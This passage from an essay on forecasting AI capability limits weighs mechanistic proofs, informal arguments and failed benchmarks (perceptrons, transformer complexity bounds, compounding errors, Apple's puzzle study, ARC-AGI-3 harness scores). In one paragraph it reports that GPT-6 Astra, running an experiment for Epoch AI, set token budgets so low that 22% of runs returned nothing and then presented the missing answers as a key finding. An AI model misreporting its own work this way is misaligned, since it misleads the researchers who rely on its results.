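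These formulas are less useful when people can measure progress directly, because they use only the fact that a claim has not been disproved yet and ignore how close it has come to being disproved. Davidson makes the same point about his own method, which he considers less useful when someone can see how much of a project is complete and how fast it is progressing. If someone claims that no model will solve 300 of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 planning tasks by the end of 2027, the scores of successive models so far are much better evidence than the survival rate of other claims.

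## How much weight does a proof or an argument from mechanism deserve?

Confidence that nobody will ever refute a claim has to rest mainly on mechanistic arguments, which conclude that a system must fail because of its design or training. Some of these arguments are theorems, and others are a few sentences of informal reasoning about what a network can learn from predicting the next word. Even a theorem can leave the claim in doubt, although its mathematics is usually sound.

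### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied scientific reports on catastrophes such as asteroid strikes. A report may put the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, but that is the probability if the report's argument is sound. Among a billion arguments that look watertight, many will have hidden flaws. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

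P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. One in a thousand is, if anything, too low an estimate of the flaw rate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of their papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

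For a limit claim, let X mean that the claim is true, and let A mean that the argument is sound and covers the systems in question. Suppose that a proof would make the claim 99% probable if it applied, that there is an even chance that it applies, and that the claim would otherwise have a probability of 15%. Then

0.99 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.57

The 15% comes from the record of similar claims. It belongs in the formula because a flaw in an argument removes one reason to believe the conclusion but doesn't make the conclusion false.

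The result also implies a likelihood ratio. A probability of 15% is odds of 0.176 to 1, and 57% is odds of 1.33 to 1, so the proof has multiplied the odds by about 7.5. Other chances of applying give very different ratios:

| Chance that the proof applies | Probability of the claim | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 57% | 7.5 |
| 90% | 91% | 55 |
| 100% | 99% | 561 |

A small doubt about whether a proof applies thus removes most of its force.

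Ord and colleagues estimate P(A) by multiplying the probabilities that the background theory is adequate, that the model derived from it is adequate, and that the calculations are correct. For a proof about neural networks, the theory includes any unproved assumption, the model is the idealised network, and the calculation is the proof itself. Calculation mistakes are common in ordinary science. About 11% of the statistical results in one sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed. But other mathematicians, and increasingly computers, check important proofs line by line, so the model is usually the weakest part. If the probabilities are 0.95 for the theory, 0.55 for the model and 0.98 for the calculation, P(A) is 51%, and most of the doubt comes from the model.

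### Four steps

A forecaster can assess a mechanistic argument as follows:

1. List the premises, including those in the definitions, such as how long the system may run and what data it learns from.
2. Ask which premises a developer could change while still building a system that the claim covers.
3. Ask whether the conclusion covers the ability as the critic claimed it. Many proofs concern perfect accuracy, the hardest possible inputs, or inputs that grow without limit. (Proofs that language models must sometimes invent facts need this check too.)
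4. Set a likelihood ratio. For a proof, estimate the chance that it applies and use the formula. For an informal argument, ask how often people could find one just as convincing for a claim that turned out to be false.

Suppose people could find an equally convincing informal argument for 90% of true claims that deep learning cannot do something, and for 60% of false ones. Such an argument would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would raise the probability that a claim is true from 15% to only 21%.

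### Perceptrons with one layer and with more

The best-known theorems about the limits of neural networks are in Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969). A perceptron has many detectors, each of which looks at part of an image. It multiplies each detector's output by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Only these weights change during training. Minsky and Papert proved, for example, that a perceptron can't tell whether the number of black pixels is odd unless at least one detector looks at every pixel.

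The proof for the smallest case takes only a few lines. Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, each on or off, and should output "yes" only when exactly one is on. Its weights are a and b, and its threshold is t.

- With both inputs off, the total is 0, so 0 must not exceed t.
- With one input on, the total is a or b, so both a and b must exceed t.
- With both on, the total is a + b, which must not exceed t.

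But if a and b each exceed t, their sum exceeds 2t, which is at least t because t is not negative. The requirements contradict each other, so training cannot find suitable weights.

Adding one more layer solves the problem. One unit in the new layer detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are, and the output unit subtracts the second signal from the first. In 1969, nobody knew whether such networks could be trained well. Minsky and Papert saw no reason to think that the perceptron's virtues would carry over to them, but left it to researchers to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile." In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that back-propagation, a way of working out how each weight contributes to the error, could train networks with hidden layers.

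Minsky and Papert's theorems are still true, and they justify near certainty in a claim about one-layer perceptrons with limited detectors. Even in 1969, they gave almost no support to a claim about neural networks in general, because adding a layer visibly breaks a premise. That broader claim depended entirely on a guess about training. Minsky and Papert labelled it as a guess, so a careful reader could have given it a very different likelihood ratio from the theorems.

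### One pass through a transformer

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a comparable result about transformers in 2023. A transformer produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer performs many operations in parallel, but the number that must happen one after another doesn't grow with the length of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal assumed that the network stores its numbers with precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. On that assumption, anything it can compute in one pass lies in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve if their gates can take majority votes.

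TC⁰ includes multiplying and sorting numbers. It probably excludes some tasks that look easy, such as keeping track of five cups through a long series of arbitrary shuffles. The exclusion is uncertain because it relied on another assumption, widely held but unproved when the paper was written, that TC⁰ is smaller than a neighbouring class of problems.

A developer can easily change the premise that the model answers in one pass. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can read it on the next pass, so it can perform more successive operations the more it writes. In later work, Merrill and Sabharwal calculated how much this adds, under some technical assumptions about the network's design. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can do anything that a machine with a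 fixed amount of memory can do in one reading of the input, which includes following the cups. If it can grow as any polynomial in the length, the model can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time.

Kambhampati's argument that a system spending constant time on each token can't be doing principled reasoning has the same weakness. It is a good argument about answers a model gives immediately, but o1-preview wrote out its reasoning before answering.

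The same steps apply to theorems that optimists cite. The result about written steps shows that suitable weights exist, not that gradient descent will find them. It refutes the claim that transformers are incapable of such tasks in principle, but not the claim that training will never produce the ability. A forecaster might therefore give the one-pass theorem a likelihood ratio of 50 or more for a claim about immediate answers to cup-shuffling problems of any length, but a ratio close to 1 for a claim about reasoning models.

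### Errors that compound

LeCun has argued in talks since 2023 that language models which write one token after another are bound to go wrong in long answers. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable ones, an answer of n tokens is acceptable with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

The same formula works for the steps of a task. With 500 steps and a 1% chance of error at each step, the chance of success is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this.

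The formula is correct if errors are independent, equally likely at every step, and impossible to undo. A developer can try to make all three assumptions false. If the model notices and corrects nine errors in ten, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% and the chance of success rises to 61%. If it corrects 99 in 100, the chance is 95%. The independence assumption matters as much. Suppose the model never errs on the easier half of tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. The average error rate is still 1%, but the chance of completing a randomly chosen task is about 50%.

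LeCun's formula does show how hard long tasks are. Even if models correct nine errors in ten, a task of 5,000 steps has only a 0.7% chance of success, and a task ten times as long needs an error rate ten times lower to have the same chance. Models also don't always correct themselves. In experiments by Gema and colleagues, some models did worse on counting questions padded with irrelevant details when they reasoned for longer.

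But the formula implies a permanent limit only if e stops falling, and METR's estimates show that the tasks models can complete have grown longer. An outside checker can also do much of the correcting. *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, mentions a computer-generated formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One invalid step would ruin such a proof, but a proof-checking program can reject the step and let the system try again. A critic who says that models fail "by themselves" has excluded the checker, but still has to account for a model's own corrections.

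LeCun's argument therefore deserves a ratio only slightly above 1 for a claim that no language model will ever complete long tasks. The formula is more useful for a claim about a specific date, because a forecaster can put measured error rates into it.

### A proof that learning human-level intelligence is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, aimed at a much larger target. They set out to prove that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, meaning that the time or data it needs grows so fast that no realistic computer could handle situations as complex as those people face.

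They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She has error-free samples of what people do in different situations, and she may use any method of machine learning, including ones nobody has invented yet. A program that behaves suitably is certain to exist. She doesn't even need to find a good one. It is enough if, with some small but non-negligible probability, she finds a program that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. The proof that she can't do this in a reasonable time has four steps:

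1. Take a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies samples of inputs with yes-or-no labels and a promise that one of two things is true: either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. Shuichi Hirahara had already proved that finding out which is true is intractable.
2. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method. Give it these samples as if the inputs were situations and the labels were human behaviour.
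3. Test the resulting program on fresh samples. If it does better than chance, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, none does.
4. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so the fast learning method can't exist.

van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI system built within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call such systems "decoys" and expect them to be wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive they look in loose tests.

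Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof's mistake is replacing human behaviour with other data. A method that learns human behaviour need not work on the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour is far more regular; a person's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything, which theorists have known for decades, but leaves open whether a fast method can learn to behave like a person.

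Guerzhoy supports this by arguing that the proof would lead to absurd conclusions. Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so the same proof would show that no network can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, although networks have done so since 2012. It would even show that no network can learn to separate bright images from dark ones.

Guerzhoy also considers a way to repair the argument. People can carry out algorithms, including ones that scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can learn the rule from examples, so human behaviour may be nearly arbitrary. But people have little working memory and would need pen and paper to do this. Learning may become much easier if the data include what they write down. Otherwise, the failure is real but uninteresting, like failing to predict messages encrypted with a secret key. Guerzhoy stresses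 that he hasn't proved that human behaviour is learnable.

His objection defeats the proof as it stands. A forecaster who leaves a 2% chance that someone will repair it should raise a 15% probability to about 17%. Even a repaired proof would cover less than many readers want. A system could do every cognitive task as well as people and still make mistakes that people wouldn't. It would meet Davidson's definition of AGI, but it would be a poor model of the mind, and van Rooij and colleagues, as cognitive scientists, care about modeling the mind.

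Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make a recent argument of this kind in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They hold that AGI is mathematically impossible because human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. This assumes that a machine needs such a model to act intelligently, which is questionable, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov without a model of his brain. Landgrebe and Smith also reject rising benchmark scores as evidence, citing contaminated training data and badly built tests. If they are right about the benchmarks, the evidence against their claim is weaker, but their premise is no better supported.

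### Losing support without becoming false

A proof can also be valid and cover the right systems, but rest on an assumption that turns out to be false. This happened in October 2026 to a group of results on attention, the operation a transformer uses to relate tokens to each other. For each token, the network computes a score against every other token and uses the scores to take a weighted average. With n tokens there are n² pairs, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. Developers would like a method whose computation grows more slowly.

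Josh Alman and Zhao Song proved in 2023 that, for some settings, no such method exists if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is true. SETH is about finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, which takes about 2ⁿ steps if you try every combination. According to SETH, for every ε above zero there is some k such that no algorithm can solve all problems with at most k variables per condition in 2^((1−ε)n) steps.

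The argument connects SETH with attention through a third problem, Orthogonal Vectors, which is to decide whether two lists of n strings of zeros and ones contain a pair, one from each list, that never have a 1 in the same position. A fast method for attention would give a fast method for Orthogonal Vectors, which would disprove SETH. Anyone who believed SETH therefore had to believe that attention was hard. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) proves similar bounds in the same way.

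Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI then published an algorithm that solves these problems, for every fixed k, in about 2^(n log log n/√log n) steps, ignoring constants in the exponent. For large enough n, this is fewer steps than SETH allows. Fortnow adds that the failure of SETH, and of a weaker hypothesis along with it, "doesn't mean their implications are false", so the results that researchers had derived from them may still be true.

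Refuting SETH doesn't supply a fast method for Orthogonal Vectors, even though such a method would have refuted SETH. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) confirms that the conjectured hardness of Orthogonal Vectors is still open and that the best known algorithm is only slightly faster than checking all pairs. Chukhin also proved, without relying on any unproved hypothesis, that circuits of fixed depth can't do much better than checking all pairs when the strings are moderately long. Real computers are not limited to such circuits, so this result only modestly supports the general conjecture.

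Bounds on attention can rest on that conjecture instead of SETH. Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, describe a bound of this kind. If Orthogonal Vectors is hard, computing attention accurately takes close to n² steps once the vectors that represent the tokens grow longer, however slowly, as n increases. Other chains of proofs are still valid "but with no valid source of hardness", according to *Unconditional Boolean Dynamic Lower Bounds from Disjointness* (2026), because AI systems also refuted the conjectures at their base. Theorists are already proposing replacements. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) bases several old bounds on a new hypothesis, while *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) uses one from 1990.

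The formula for flawed arguments shows how far a forecast should fall. Suppose someone gave SETH a 90% chance of being true and thought the attention bound had a 60% chance of holding even if SETH was false. Their probability for the bound was 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 96%. Once SETH is refuted, it should fall to 60%. It shouldn't fall to zero, because refuting SETH removes a reason to believe the bound but doesn't disprove it.

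In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), but that computer scientists probably wouldn't disprove it in the near future. It stood for another ten years. Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) includes a draft from about two years earlier on why people believed three such assumptions. The reasons it gave were that many people had failed to find better algorithms, and his own opinion. All three assumptions were disproved within a month, while a fourth that he favoured turned out to be true.

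Four favourites are not a fair sample, and the same advance in AI led to all three refutations. But the episode shows a weakness in premises that rest mainly on failed attempts to refute them. Such a premise is only as strong as those attempts, and AI systems have suddenly made serious attempts much easier.

The bound may also never have covered what developers wanted. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (2026) restates Alman and Song's theorem and points out that it rules out only very accurate approximation, with an error that shrinks as a power of n. The theorem left open whether developers could give up some of that accuracy for speed. Fast, very accurate methods already existed for cases where the vectors representing the tokens are short and have small entries. Huang and Chen have since found a faster method for vectors of any fixed length. Its running time grows almost in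 proportion to n for vectors of two or three numbers, but for 64 numbers, a common size in real transformers, their formula gives about n^1.94, hardly an improvement on n². Developers can also replace standard attention with a different operation, to which the theorem doesn't apply.

Refutations can be just as remote from practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the new algorithm amounts to trying every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts that no version of it will ever beat the standard method in practice. An argument that used SETH to show that real machines can't do something would have failed in October 2026, even though no machine had become faster.

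### Do language models lack a world model?

The best-known informal argument is Marcus's claim that language models lack a world model, an internal account of how things and people behave. In a 2022 reply to Alexander, he attributed the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to larger collections of data about how people string words together. He argued that such data helps a system match patterns but doesn't give it comprehension, so its answers remain unreliable. He predicted that it might take three paragraphs instead of one to make GPT-4 fail, but that it would still fail.

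Other researchers had independently found failures like the ones he described. The company AI21 had shown that its language model made many errors of the same type, such as letting plentiful old information outweigh newer facts. It had also shown that a hybrid with symbolic components corrected some of them. If adding explicit rules fixes an error, the pure model may well have lacked something the rules supply.

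Alexander accepted the errors but denied that they revealed a missing part. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he suggested that people have world models only in a loose sense, as messy habits of thought that approximate one at their best. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. A five-year-old has all the parts of the brain that an adult has, so poor answers can come from a weak version of the right mechanism.

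Alexander also recalled the psychologist A. R. Luria's interviews with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one man that all bears are white where there is always snow and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow, then asked what colour the bears there are. The man replied that he had seen only black bears and didn't talk about what he hadn't seen. Alexander took such answers as a sign that people build logical reasoning out of simpler abilities, given age, effort and the right culture.

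He argued that size might be enough. One part of the brain can often take over the work of another, so the parts may start out much alike and specialise through learning. The roughly five million years separating chimpanzees from humans were enough to enlarge the brain but probably not to redesign it. Greater size had already improved GPT, and he suggested, in a comparison he called irresponsible, that the brain might be a thousand times larger than GPT-3. He was "close to 50-50" on this theory, and gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning.

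Alexander's evidence is weak. One child is a small sample, and similar scores don't imply similar reasoning. The man who wouldn't discuss unseen bears may have understood the question and chosen not to answer it. But Alexander was disputing a claim that scaling could not work, so he only had to show that it might.

Judged by the four steps, Marcus's argument is incomplete. It assumes that reliable reasoning about everyday life needs a world model and that a network trained to predict text can't form one. The second premise covers only that kind of training, and developers can add images, actions or rewards for correct answers. More seriously, his main evidence for that premise is the list of errors, so the argument adds little to the failed tests. He also gives no way to look inside a network and tell whether it has a world model. Merrill and Sabharwal, by contrast, identify a class of tasks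 on which a one-pass transformer should fail as the input grows, and anyone can test that prediction.

Marcus proposed a bet on GPT-4's failures, but Alexander declined because he expected Marcus to win. The bet would not have helped settle their disagreement, since a result that both sides think likely has a likelihood ratio close to 1, however striking the failures are. Marcus's argument might deserve a ratio of 1.5 for the claim that no text-trained model will ever reason reliably about everyday life. It was a better guide to the next few years, since later models kept making some of the same kinds of errors.

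### When the argument should override the record

A forecaster should set the record aside when a proof covers every system in the claim and no developer could build a system that avoids its premises. Gasarch gives an example from geometry in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). For centuries people "knew" that nobody could divide an arbitrary angle into three equal parts with a ruler and compass, but they had no proof and no idea what one would look like. Pierre Wantzel proved it in 1837. Since then, neither the many failed attempts nor confident people's mistakes about other impossibilities have added any evidence about whether it can be done. However, the proof covers only an unmarked ruler, and Archimedes knew that the task is possible with two marks on the ruler.

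The post is mainly about multiplying large tables of numbers, where a proof followed the record within weeks. In October 2026 OpenAI found a method for n-by-n tables that takes about n^2.25 steps. Gasarch recalls that if nobody had improved on it for a month or so, he would have begun to think 2.25 was the best possible exponent, but it never occurred to him that anyone would prove it. OpenAI proved it in November for all methods built from ordinary arithmetic operations, so how long the record had stood no longer mattered as evidence.

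Strong impossibility proofs usually apply to people and to every other kind of machine too, so they seldom support a claim that deep learning in particular will fail. Arguments aimed at neural networks tend to depend on a design choice, such as a single layer, a single pass, or no error correction, and developers have changed all three. Such an argument can support a claim about the design it assumes, but it supports a claim about deep learning in general only if it also covers the designs that developers might try next.

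An informal argument can still outweigh the record if it correctly predicts something unexpected. Suppose a critic argues from compounding errors that success on a task of n steps will fall as (1 − e)ⁿ, and that e, the error rate per step, will not change over the next three generations of models. Suppose both predictions come true. If this result had a probability of 0.8 given the critic's account and 0.1 otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 8. That would raise a probability of 15% to 59%, slightly higher than the proof would raise it with an even chance of applying.

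Expert opinion without such a prediction deserves much less weight. In 2022 Fortnow wrote that machine learning seemed unable to learn simple arithmetic, and that the field was a long way from an AI that could fill in the details of his proofs and verify them. He now says he failed to imagine AI models finding the proofs themselves in less than five years. He has stopped predicting what AI will prove next, except that he still believes settling P versus NP, the central open problem of his field, needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. He knows the problem as well as almost anyone, but he names no premise about AI that others could test, so his belief should move a forecast only a little away from the record.

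## What does a failed test show?

Most new claims that deep learning cannot do something rest on a test that current models failed, sometimes with a mechanistic argument to explain the failure. The more often a model that has the ability would fail the test anyway, the less the failure should change a forecast.

Suppose a model that lacks the ability would fail the test 98% of the time and pass by luck the other 2%. Suppose also that a model with the ability would fail 70% of the time because the testers wrote a confusing prompt and allowed too little time. The likelihood ratio of a failure is then 0.98/0.70 = 1.4. Someone who began with a 50% probability that the model lacks the ability should raise it only to 58% after a failure.

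Elicitation means the prompts, tools, time and training used to bring out what a model can do. Better elicitation lowers the 70% but hardly changes the 98%, since a clearer prompt can't help a model that lacks the ability:

| Chance that a capable model fails | Likelihood ratio of a failure | Probability of a real limit, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.4 | 58% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 71% |
| 20% | 4.9 | 83% |
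| 5% | 19.6 | 95% |

Improving a poor test is better than repeating it. Three failures under quite different setups, each with the 70% figure, give a combined ratio of about 2.7, but three failures under the same setup may leave the ratio close to 1.4, because one confusing prompt can cause all three failures.

Training a model on similar problems is an imperfect way to find out whether it already has an ability, because enough practice may teach the ability instead of revealing it. This matters for a claim about one finished model, but much less for a claim about deep learning in general. Deep learning is a method of training, so an ability that a network gains from further training still counts.

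### Performance and competence

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied an old distinction from linguistics and cognitive science to the failures of neural networks. The distinction is between competence, the knowledge or capacity a system has, and performance, what the system does on a given occasion. Performance also depends on factors like memory, eyesight and the form the answer has to take. For example, people who can't follow a very long sentence may still know the grammar of their language.

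Firestone's main examples came from image recognition. Researchers can make a network misclassify a photograph with changes too small for people to notice. This may show that the network has a poorer grasp of objects than people do, but it may also show that human eyes can't register such small changes. He recommended "species-fair" comparisons, in which researchers put similar constraints on people and machines, or give each a version of the task that suits it.

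Anyone can abuse this distinction by dismissing every failure as a failure of performance, and then no test could reveal a missing ability. People who blame a constraint should therefore name it and show that the failure goes away when they remove it.

The way a model fails can also help show whether it has learned a rule. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, expect a system that has learned a rule to get gradually worse on larger cases as its memory or precision runs out. A system that has only learned the patterns in its training data should collapse soon after the cases go beyond that data. The small models they trained to add were almost perfect on numbers of the lengths used in training but collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research didn't remove the collapse, although many moved it to longer numbers.

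### How a capable model can fail

Sometimes the tested model is out of date. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months, the best models went from barely being able to beat the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning more than nine in ten runs at its base difficulty. A failure from the start of that period doesn't show what the best models could do by the end of it.

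A model may also fail a test because its token budget is too small for it to finish answering. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to run on other models. Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then treated the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Human researchers can make the same mistake, and readers who see only an average score can't tell wrong answers from missing ones.

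A test without tools is fair if the claim is about what a model can do unaided. It is much weaker evidence of what the same model could do with a calculator or a programming language, and many people now use these systems with such tools.

Questions about spelling cause a different problem. A model receives "strawberry" as a few numbers, each standing for a chunk of text, rather than as ten letters. To count the r's, it has to have learned how the chunks are spelled. If it counts correctly once someone puts spaces between the letters, the form of the input caused the failure, rather than an inability to count.

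Finally, the question may have no solution, or the official answer may be wrong. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) cites an analysis which found that 30% of the labels in a Google dataset on emotions were wrong. A model that judged every example correctly would score about 70% on it. The paper also cites an experiment in which changing the order of multiple-choice answers changed accuracy by up to 25 percentage points, so a low score may partly reflect the order of the answers.

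### Apple's puzzles

One much-discussed set of failures came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
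- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row change sides by sliding and jumping.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World is the block-stacking task that Kambhampati's group had also used.

Shojaee and colleagues tested models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each model 25 times on each puzzle size, let the DeepSeek and Claude models use up to 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a program. The models could not use tools.

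On easy puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds solved almost none of the hard ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which a reasoning model's accuracy collapsed, the model began to write less reasoning, although it had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

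*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human co-author credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected that the study's tests could not "distinguish reasoning from typing". The easier of its two main criticisms to check concerned River Crossing. The first version of the study included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three. No sequence of crossings can take that many pairs across safely, so the models were certain to fail these puzzles.

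The other criticism was that long solutions don't fit into the space allowed. If each move takes about ten tokens, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens. The prompt required the full list of moves in both the reasoning and the answer, which would bring the total to about 82,000, well over the limit. For 15 disks, a single list would take about 330,000.

Shojaee and colleagues revised the paper, dropping River Crossing with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks, and argued that their main findings stood. The models' accuracy had started to collapse at seven or eight disks, where a solution needs only 127 or 255 moves. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves, long before a model could have run out of tokens. These results are a good answer to the objection about output limits.

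It is a weaker answer to a simpler explanation, that the models knew what to do but occasionally slipped. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of error on every move and never corrects itself. LeCun's formula for compounding errors then gives these chances of solving the puzzle:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
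| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

Each extra disk doubles the length of the solution, so accuracy collapses within a few disks even though the model is equally good at every move. When the work grows this fast, a sudden collapse doesn't show that the model lacks the rule. Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random word choice caused the collapse by making DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most likely next token. Its accuracy still collapsed, and slightly earlier. But a model can make mistakes even when its output isn't random.

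The experiment with the algorithm fits this explanation too. If the models had failed because they couldn't find a method, being told the method should have helped. Since it didn't, they probably had trouble carrying out a long procedure accurately, which is a real weakness but different from being unable to plan.

The failures on small River Crossing puzzles are harder to explain away. Three pairs can cross in 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually broke a rule after about four. It could make about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi. At an error rate of 1% per move, it would finish 11 moves about 90% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few examples of this puzzle with more than two pairs. If they are right, the models depended heavily on having seen similar solutions.

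Shojaee and colleagues also defend the ban on tools by comparing it to an exam. A teacher who sets an integral already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student can work it out, so using software would defeat the purpose. The ban is reasonable for testing a claim about unaided reasoning, but for a claim about what AI systems can do, it excludes the obvious solution, which is to write a program of a few lines that solves Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks.

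Later in 2025, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al.) repeated two of the experiments. When models were allowed to solve Tower of Hanoi in stages, they still had trouble at about eight disks, so output limits did not fully explain the failures. In River Crossing, however, models solved some puzzles with more than 100 pairs once the test included only solvable ones, so the earlier failures were not due to size alone.

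The study still shows that the models of early 2025, without tools, could not reliably carry out a procedure of a few hundred moves and sometimes failed at a much shorter one. Its suggestion of a fundamental barrier has much less support. The experiment could not distinguish a barrier from an error rate that later models might reduce, and within a year Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of Corrêa and colleagues' planning tasks than the best conventional planner.

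### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all the games, but when the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%.

Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapted one. A harness is the program that passes information between the model and the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses it when the conversation gets long.

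| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

At medium effort, a model capable of scoring 98% scored almost 60 percentage points lower because of the setup, so a 70% chance that a capable model fails is not far-fetched. Higher effort recovered some of the loss on the standard setup but made almost no difference on the adapted one. Extra spending does not explain the gap, since the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, less than the roughly $26,000 for the run that scored 62.7%.

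The scores have risen since then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one in November. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a winning score of 72.56% in a separate contest for programs that can run offline.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% as Astra's score. A sceptical news report by Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the result to the setup. Each is partly right, and which score matters depends on which system the claimed limit applies to.

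The adapted score is the better guide for judging a claim about deep learning. ARC Prize says the adapted harness gives Astra access to its own earlier reasoning but no rules, solutions or search program. A person who forgot everything between turns except a page of notes would also play worse, but that wouldn't show that people can't learn games. The adapted score would be a worse guide if the harness contained code written for these games, because the programmers would then have done part of the work.

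The standard score is more useful for comparing models under identical conditions, or for predicting how Astra will do in a product that discards its reasoning between requests. A critic could also restrict a claim to networks with no outside memory. That narrower claim might still be true, but it would not cover the systems that companies sell.

The claim that deep learning can't work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by exploring it has therefore failed. It looked strong in March because every leading model scored close to zero. Although those scores were excellent evidence of what the models available in March could do, they were poor evidence of what models would be able to do by September.

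ARC Prize found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result "*extraordinarily* vindicating", since he has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world. If a trained network learned to do this by itself, the result supports his view that good reasoning needs symbols but counts against the view that deep learning can't supply them. Marcus points out that little is known about how the system works, and that the main open question is how robust the ability is.

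### Passing without the ability

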